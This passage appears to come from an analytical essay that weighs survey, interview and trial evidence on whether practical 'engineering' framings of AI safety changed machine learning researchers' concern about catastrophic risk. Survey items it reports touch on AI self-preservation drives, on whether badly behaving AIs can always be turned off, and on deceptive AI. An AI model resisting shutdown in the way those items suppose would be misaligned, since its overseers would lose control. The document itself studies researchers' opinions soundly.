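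Gates also asked some researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three were already doing such work. Among those who also gave a view on the misalignment argument, 32% of those who called it valid were interested or already involved, compared with 31% of those who did not. This comparison is rough because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments about alignment work, to avoid frustrating them, so the sceptics who did answer were probably unusually open-minded.

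What people say at the end of a friendly interview is evidently a poor guide to what they will do. Eleven of the 13 interested researchers answered the question about new actions, and none had taken any in the first few months. Of the 12 people who reported a new action, seven had said during the interview that they would not work on alignment, and the other five had given no answer.

Most of the researchers who showed some interest wanted more information, a more specific research question, or some incentive. Some of those who were not interested said they would need to see examples of these risks in current systems. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* therefore recommends offering researchers concrete projects close to their existing work instead of general philosophical ideas. This is good evidence that the engineering framing can recruit people, but much weaker evidence that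 it can change what they believe, since the researchers were explaining what would get them to do the work.

### Researchers already in near-term safety

The result that comes closest to testing the first account concerns researchers who already worked on practical safety. Gates's analysis sorted people into subfields using their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Of the 17 people in the "near-term safety and related" category, 14 (82%) called the misalignment argument valid at some point, compared with 41 of the other 78 (53%). Twelve of the 17 accepted the shutdown argument.

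Gates had also asked the researchers to describe their own areas, and the analysis used their answers to classify them a second way. Six described their work as near-term safety. Five of the six accepted each argument, but none was counted as expecting general AI within 50 years.

These results suggest that people in practical safety can find the argument logically sound while thinking the danger won't arise until their grandchildren's time. They would share the concern only in the weakest of the four senses, accepting that an argument is valid. This is roughly what the second account predicts, but the numbers are far too small to establish it.

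The two results also describe different sets of people. The website category covers privacy, fairness, security, interpretability and robustness, and includes long-term safety researchers, so some of the 17 were probably in the field because they already accepted the argument. At least one person in that category expected general AI within 50 years, so the combination of agreement and distant dates does not hold under the website classification.

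Some researchers gave more than one answer about timing, but the comparison between subfields counts only one answer per person. Anyone who expressed great uncertainty was put in a "wide range" group, even if they also mentioned a date within 50 years. Four people in the whole sample did both. If any of them worked on near-term safety, the sorting would partly explain why no near-term safety researchers were counted as giving a date within 50 years.

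Chance could explain a good deal. About a fifth of the researchers with a view on timing were in the under-50-years group, so the probability that a random six would include none of them is about 26% (0.8⁶). The high acceptance of the misalignment argument among the 17 is not very unusual either. The correlation has a p-value of 0.024, so a link at least that strong would turn up about once in 40 tries if there were no real connection. But the analysis compared a dozen subfields, and with 12 independent tries the chance of at least one such result is about 25%.

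The themes were also counted informally. One person, who knew what the project was about, assigned most of the labels to transcript passages. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check everything. Gates called the analysis of subfields "chaotic" and said nobody should trust it.

Even a large and careful version could not have separated selection from conversion, because Gates interviewed each person only once.

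When Gates asked interviewees whether they would work on alignment, some replied that they already worked on safety, meaning near-term safety, and did not notice that Gates was asking about something else. An advocate who had brought such people into safety might count them as successes, and they might agree, without either side realising that the other had a different problem in mind.

### The readings researchers preferred

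For the pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 researchers introductory materials on AI safety. The participants were randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative they found it.

Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" came first on all three measures, though participants saw only its introduction and first three posts. A talk by Gates about the interviews came second, followed by an essay in which Sam Bowman, a language researcher, urges colleagues to engage with AI safety. Schulman's notes on common arguments about alignment and a short essay by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, were in the middle. A talk by Christiano came sixth. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods and Joe Carlsmith's talk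 on existential risk from power-seeking AI took the last two places. Gates and Burns noted that people in effective altruism tend to like the three lowest-ranked items.

Three of the authors on this list, Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their pieces ranked first, fourth and sixth, so having a respected technical author was not enough to make a piece popular. The participants' comments suggest that content mattered too. Several wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or fear.

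None of the three ratings measures whether anyone changed their mind. One reader pointed out that an article with nothing to do with AI risk could have won. The favourite was close to being such an article, because the posts participants read barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Their main point is that AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways as they grow, which few machine learning researchers would dispute.

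Gates's talk came second, even though it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout and Gates is not an AI researcher. So an explicit discussion of catastrophe does not always put researchers off. The talk described what other machine learning researchers thought, including their objections, which may have made it feel less preachy. The participants also knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them, but Gates doubted that this made much difference, since they were willing to criticise the talk in their comments.

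The authors' reputations may also have influenced the ratings. Readers may call a claim deep if it comes from someone they admire but speculative if it comes from a stranger. Giving different readers the same text under different names would have tested this, but the pilot was not designed to do so. It had 28 participants, and its eight items differed in author, length, format and content, so the results cannot show which feature made the favourites popular.

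### Field's survey and its two clusters

For a 2025 survey, Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, then rewrote the nine most common as statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most recipients had published at NeurIPS. Field also included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, a training programme that funded the survey.

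Respondents scored each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the statements about general AI, the term meant systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average scores for seven of the nine statements were as follows.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
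| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

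The career percentages that Field reports fit a group of 86 people rather than the full 111, and the averages for safety researchers fit a group of only seven. Most of those seven came from a single fellowship, so their averages are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

Of the three groups, industry respondents were the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time and the most inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. This fits the second account, but with only about 14 industry respondents, the pattern is at most suggestive.

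The groups differed only slightly on whether advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation. They disagreed much more about whether people could turn off a badly behaved system and how far away general AI is. Showing that a machine might try to stay on would therefore do little to persuade an academic, who is more likely to doubt that it could succeed or that anyone will build it soon.

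Field found that answers tended to fall into two clusters. In the first, which Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool, people who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and that people could turn them off. In the second, the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent, people who believed that AIs will develop self-preservation drives also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

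These correlations between answers do not divide the respondents into two camps. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves professional attention and that the loudest warnings are exaggerated, so the 77% is not a count of people who are worried.

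### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight is one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so most of these respondents knew little or nothing about one of the framing's own terms.

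Some of this ignorance comes from ordinary specialisation. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of, or had only heard of, empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory. The abstract of Field's paper also overstates the ignorance. It says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew the safety terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less inclined to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

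Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching researchers the concepts should make them more concerned, and practical safety courses would be a promising way to do it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the subject is silly, so the correlation between knowledge and concern would look the same even if learning had no effect on concern.

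The way Field recruited respondents could also create the correlation. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 10 are safety fellows, all of whom know a certain term and none of whom think the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 16 know the term and 74 don't, and half of each group thinks the risks are overstated. Overall, 8 of the 26 people who know the term (31%) hold that view, compared with 37 of the 74 who don't (50%). This 19-point gap appears even though knowing the term makes no difference to anyone outside the fellowship. Calculating the correlation among academics alone would remove this effect, but it still wouldn't show whether the learning or the concern came first.

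In Gates's interviews, 30 of the 55 researchers who called the misalignment argument valid had never heard of AI alignment. Many people therefore accept the argument the first time they hear it. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that people who had heard of safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic, but it describes the link as weak. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* also found, in a much larger survey, that researchers who had thought most about advanced AI were more sympathetic to alignment research. People choose what to read and think about, so these associations do not show that exposure to the ideas made them more sympathetic.

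### A randomised trial of four readings

Random assignment avoids this problem because respondents don't choose what they read. Field built a small trial into the survey. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts that software chose at random, and rated the statements again.

Some respondents read an excerpt from the essay by Russell that Gates and Burns had used, which summarises the fear that machines will pursue the wrong objectives. Others read an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies. A third group read part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid progress in the near future. The rest formed the baseline group and read a *Wired* article that describes a technique for blocking malicious uses of AI and mentions neither general AI nor existential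 risk.

Respondents were slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the changes were too small for Field to rule out chance, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Respondents rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not measurably change their beliefs. That is a good reason not to treat popularity in the earlier pilot as a test of persuasion.

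Field interprets the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and hard to shift, which may be true, but the trial was too small to show it. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. Answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so the standard error of the difference between two groups' final averages is about 1.2 × √(2/22), or 0.36 points. The trial had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was at least about 2.8 times that standard error, or one full point.

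Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, because it removes lasting differences between people. Even so, the trial could easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point. It probably would have detected a shift of 1.7 points, the gap between the academics and the safety researchers. Given these results, five minutes of reading is unlikely to turn a typical sceptic into a worried researcher, but it could still have a modest effect.

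Another difficulty is that 24 people stopped before the last part of the survey. If an alarming text drove sceptics away, its remaining readers would no longer be comparable with the readers of the *Wired* article. Some who did finish were irritated. Asked what was implausible about their text, one respondent complained about naive extrapolation from a graph and said they would have made a fortune on the stock market if trends predicted the future.

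The choice of baseline matters most for the engineering framing. Field's baseline, the text that was meant to have no effect on concern, was the *Wired* article. It presents a practical safeguard for present systems and leaves out catastrophe, so it resembles the engineering framing more than the other three texts do. A direct test of gentle introductions would compare a similar article with an explicit argument and survey readers again after several months, since supporters of gentle introductions expect them to work slowly. Field measured opinions only once after the reading, a few minutes later.

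### Later attempts at persuasion

Later efforts have reached more people or spent more time with them, but none has randomly assigned machine learning researchers to different arguments and followed them for months. Arkose, a non-profit that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into safety research, held individual calls averaging 37 minutes with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. In the same call, staff introduced the catastrophic risks, discussed how research on them related to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs or funding.

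Of the professionals who gave feedback straight after their first call with Arkose, 78% said that it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 41% of all those who had a call are known to have said this. The acceleration was usually modest. In Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, which covers an earlier set of 86 responses, 61.6% reported speeding up by no more than three months. Someone who sped up by only a few weeks was probably heading towards safety already. The calls also reached a selected group, since only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded.

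*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides better measurements of belief, though for a different audience. It surveyed people at Harvard in March 2026 before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people with matched answers, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

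People who were new to the subject moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher range afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who described their knowledge of the arguments as expert, none moved up and two moved down. The experts had started from a similar position, so they also had room to rise. They had probably considered Soares's arguments long before they arrived, and some may have found Kestin's replies less familiar.

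If the same is true of machine learning researchers, an explicit argument will affect people most the first time they hear it, and repeating it will achieve little. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and most were not researchers. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they measured the change within about an hour, when people may feel some pressure to agree with the speaker.

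Much longer exposure to the arguments does not necessarily bring people closer to agreement. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people concerned about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics to debate for eight weeks in 2023. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on it, but the two sides converged very little, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and only two were specialists in the subject.

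The sceptics agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so their doubts did not depend on its never arriving. They tended to expect that change would be gradual and the world would adapt. Yet even they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within a thousand years at 30%. Gates concluded that believing general AI will come may be close to a prerequisite for worry, but these sceptics show that it is far from sufficient.

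Progress in AI may since have done more than any reading or conversation to change what researchers regard as a serious risk. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Almost all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without human help, as a natural consequence of that automation. Three and a half years earlier, only about one in five researchers in Gates's sample had clearly expected general AI within 50 years.

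The two sets of interviews are not directly comparable. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published on self-improving AI or related topics, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. That gap could reflect what the company researchers have seen, since they see the newest systems first, but it could equally reflect who chooses to work at those companies.

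## What surveys of machine learning researchers show about concern

Gates and Field together heard from about two hundred people. Other teams have surveyed thousands of machine learning researchers, and one has repeated its questions over several years. These surveys can show whether concern about catastrophe spread through the profession as the engineering framing did. Support for safety research grew considerably after 2016, but the typical researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe hardly changed.

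### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 survey took place the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, so it gives a rough picture of the profession before that paper's engineering framing could have had much effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered their critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 and described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

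In 2022 the team invited a random half of the researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 people (17%) took part. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from six venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The response rate was somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023.

In the main question about risk, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

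| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers answer this question on the assumption that the machines will exist, so their answers leave out one of the most common reasons for dismissing the danger, which is doubt that anyone will ever build them. A researcher who answers 5% but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the machines will ever be built would put the overall risk from them at 2.5%.

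In 2023, nearly all respondents also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
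| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

### How a median of 5% fits with a large worried minority

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so it does not depend on how high the upper half goes. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The median is 5%, but four of the ten gave 10% or more, and the mean is 15.4%. The real answers to the general question about extinction were similarly skewed, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares noted when they reused the question for their Harvard audience.

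People also tend to give round numbers. On that general question, at least half of respondents gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more, so at most 3% gave an answer in between. If another 4% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, and a newspaper could have reported that researchers were twice as worried.

The median can also stay the same when opinion changes a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. The identical medians since 2016 show that the middle researcher was never close to certain of safety and never thought catastrophe likely, but they don't show that opinion stayed the same.

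When asked privately in 2016, half of the researchers who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Supporters of the engineering framing had expected an audience that found talk of extinction absurd, but some of the people it later attracted may not have needed persuading that the danger existed.

### Support for safety research

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their abilities. Its examples included making systems easier to interpret, formally verifying them, and studying long-term existential risk, so a respondent could want more safety research for several unrelated reasons. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about bias, which made no significant difference to their answers.

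In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues used a narrower definition of AI safety in a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (20%) took part. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority. But the definition stressed making systems robust and trustworthy, which is close to what any good engineer wants.

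The same survey included the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and Grace and colleagues report that the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. At least half of those who answered therefore put the chance at 2% or less. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of them gave such a low estimate and were also among the 68% who wanted more safety research. The true overlap is probably larger. These researchers supported safety research without being very concerned about catastrophe, which the second account says is true of many people in the field.

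Support rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2019, and was still 68% in 2022. If the figures are comparable, nearly all the growth came in the three years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", before the release of GPT-3 or ChatGPT. This would fit the idea that the engineering framing made safety respectable. However, the change of definition could account for part of the rise between 2016 and 2019, and only 167 people answered the question in 2016. The rise between the AI Impacts rounds of 2016 and 2022 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

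Researchers who say safety should have higher priority are also judging it against the priority it has when they answer, which was very low in 2016. The field has grown since then, so the same answer now implies support for a higher level of priority than it did in 2016.

In other answers from 2023, respondents again took the subject seriously without fully sharing the alarm. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 55% attributed other people's concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

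### What worries researchers most

Existential risk looks much less prominent when researchers choose the subject themselves. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey their team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some in two or three.

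Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%). Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% is a narrow count of people worried about catastrophe. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent quoted under disempowerment predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to the outcome in the AI Impacts questions. Together with the 3.4%, these categories add up to 12%, but some answers may be in more than one of them, and some people who mention alignment have smaller failures in mind. A broader count would therefore still be a small minority, somewhere between 4% and 12%.

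The same researcher could easily belong to the 47% in one survey and the 97% in the other. She might think there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity within the next two centuries, and be certain that faked videos are already damaging elections. She would answer 10% to the AI Impacts question, which is about the probability of extinction. The UCL question allows only one greatest worry, and she would name faked videos because that harm is certain and is happening now.

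Answers also depend on whether the survey question mentions extinction. If it does, respondents have to think about extinction at least briefly, while an open question measures what is already on their minds. Researchers who name a more immediate problem as their biggest worry may still think precautions against extinction are worthwhile.

The results differ partly because the two surveys used different questions. AI Impacts found an order of concerns similar to UCL's when, in 2023, it gave respondents a list of 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of manipulated public opinion. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its makers had not set its goals correctly came seventh by the share who expressed extreme concern. The samples also differed,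 since AI Impacts surveyed authors at the leading AI venues, while UCL also included social scientists who study AI and people from other sciences who use it.

Still, differences in wording don't fully explain the results. One would expect someone who firmly believed that everyone had a 5% chance of dying because of AI to mention it more often than hype. Either many researchers think the danger is too distant to worry about, or they don't hold the 5% estimate firmly. In both cases, the AI Impacts median doesn't measure worry in the ordinary sense.

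### Who chose to answer

Most people invited to these surveys did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to accept, the surveys would exaggerate the profession's concern. To reduce this risk in 2023, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also sent at least four reminders and offered each participant $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

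Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. These differences seem to have had little effect on the main results. The median probability of extinction was 5% among respondents in both universities and industry, and answers differed little by seniority.

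Grace reports in AI Impacts' FAQ that respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about these effects a great deal, so committed safety researchers were too few to have produced the median.

Few people quit the 2023 survey after seeing the questions, either. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and optional questions had an average answer rate of 96%. Dropout could have biased the 2022 survey more, because only 73% finished. If the less interested dropped out that year, the 2022 figures for concern would be too high, and some of the apparent fall by 2023 would come from differences in who finished the survey.

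These checks make a large bias in the median unlikely, but the estimated share of worried researchers could still be biased. Two professors with the same job, country and citation count may not be equally willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI. If researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more were twice as likely as everyone else to take part, their true share would be about 23%, not 38%. That would still be a large minority in a profession whose members supposedly found the idea silly.

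The UCL survey is more vulnerable to this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and they assume some self-selection took place. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. The direction of any bias is hard to determine, because people annoyed by talk of extinction had as much reason to respond as people frightened by it.

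### Whether researchers have a probability to report

A deeper objection is that the probabilities researchers give may not correspond to anything they believe. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the AI Impacts questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published by their centre, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, says that expert answers are valuable as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

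Grace largely accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. She argues that they were still worth asking for, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers show this to be false. Whether researchers had an opinion before the survey matters for judging the engineering framing, but their skill at forecasting doesn't.

There are signs that many respondents did not have settled views. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the 2023 forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The answers about extinction were also inconsistent, though less so. The median probability was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for extinction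 from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap in the share giving 10% or more (51% against 47%) is small enough to be chance, but a group with settled views should still have given the narrower event the lower figure.

A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, found a far larger effect among members of the public. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events beforehand, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers respond similarly, their 5% could mean "very unlikely".

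AI Impacts reasonably replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave figures well above 5%, and it would be odd if they too had meant a tiny chance. People who have thought more about the subject do not give lower numbers, though we would expect them to if reflection corrected an error.

This reply applies to people who have a tiny probability in mind and report it badly, but less to people who have no probability in mind and make one up. When they answer 5%, they may mean only that they think the outcome is unlikely and can't rule it out. That is more than accepting that an argument is valid, but it isn't the stable estimate a survey would need to detect a change of mind.

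Questions that ask for agreement instead of a number are also hard to interpret, because the answer depends on how respondents understand a single word. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% of 327 respondents agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. One person may call a 1% chance plausible, while another may use the word only for chances of 30% or more.

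The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these estimates are less alarming than they sound beside the 5% figure.

### Answers by research area and prior thought

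If practical safety work makes people worry, safety researchers should report more concern than their colleagues in these surveys. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team has published risk estimates by research area. However, AI Impacts asked some respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and everyone was supposed to answer the main question about extremely bad outcomes. Its anonymised data are public, so somebody could compare people in robustness or interpretability with people in other areas, such as computer vision. This would show whether their estimates differ, but not whether safety work made people more worried or attracted those who already were.

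The closest published substitute is a comparison by how much respondents had previously thought about the subject. On the extinction questions, those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. On the main question about long-run outcomes, the median was 5% for both groups. Grace and colleagues caution that the concern may have come before the thinking. Thinking about superintelligence is also a different activity from studying robustness.

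Researchers with more years in their field tend to be slightly less concerned. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their current field and 48.0% of those with twenty or more. So ordinary technical experience alone does not seem to make researchers more worried, unless older generations were less worried to begin with and this hides the effect.

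In the UCL survey, about 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. This fits what Gates found in interviews, and it suggests that someone could work on robustness for years without coming to worry about catastrophe, if nothing in the work changed their mind about how capable AI will become.

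### What a trend in the whole profession can show

Attitudes to the pace of AI appear to have shifted since 2023, when 35% of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity and 39% preferred faster progress. A year later, four in ten UCL respondents disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. That November, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ too much for these figures to establish a trend. If concern has risen, it rose a decade after the engineering framing and alongside very rapid progress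 in AI, which is the more obvious cause.

Even a perfect series of surveys would have trouble isolating the framing's effect, because the profession's membership keeps changing. The median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had worked in their area for five years, so about half had entered it since 2018 and could not have been persuaded between 2016 and 2018. Median concern could stay constant even if longer-serving researchers grew more worried, because calmer newcomers could make up the other half of the sample.

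The surveys do count against the strongest version of the first account, in which practical safety work gradually makes the whole profession take catastrophe seriously. Between 2016 and 2023, the share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose by 21 percentage points, with no matching rise in the median estimate of the probability of disaster.

The surveys provide very little information about the smaller number of people who took up safety work themselves. Suppose that 6% of the profession did so, and that a third of them raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from below 10% to above it. That would be a great success for the framing, but it would add only two percentage points to the share of the profession with estimates above 10%. The standard error of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 shares is about 2.3 points, so the surveys could not reliably detect a change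 of that size.

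## The Center for AI Safety's attempt to make researchers address existential risk

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety offered machine learning researchers money to explain how their technical work related to existential risk. Earlier advocates of the engineering framing had mostly discussed practical problems separately from extinction, but the Center combined the two. Its programmes are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether researchers who come for the practical problems will go on to consider existential risk, although nobody designed them as an experiment.

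### Hendrycks before the Center

Hendrycks came to the Center from research on robustness. In 2019 he, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich showed that anomaly detectors, which flag inputs unlike their training data, get much better at spotting unfamiliar outliers if they are also trained on a wide variety of real ones. In 2021 he and a large group that included Steinhardt analysed how well models handle data unlike their training data. By then he was also working on machine ethics. For one project, he and his colleagues labelled the morality of actions throughout 25 text adventure games so that researchers could measure whether an AI player behaves morally while trying to win. A guide to analysing existential risk followed in 2022.

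Hendrycks was thinking about a safety agenda well before he published these papers, so their results can't be what first interested him in safety, although the order of publication resembles the first account's path from practical faults to catastrophe. When "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" came out in 2021, he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had begun planning its contents five years earlier, in about 2016. The date doesn't show what he thought about extinction at the time, since a person can plan a list of engineering problems without fearing it. He fits the third account better than the first, though the evidence is weaker than it is for Steinhardt or Christiano.

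### An agenda that only hinted at extinction

Hendrycks and his three co-authors said little about extinction in the 2021 agenda. Hendrycks explained why in the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers follow alignment research. They had not used the term "AGI" because they did not want to alienate the intended audience. To avoid "needless dismissiveness", they had left existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or written of "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could help against engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI systems.

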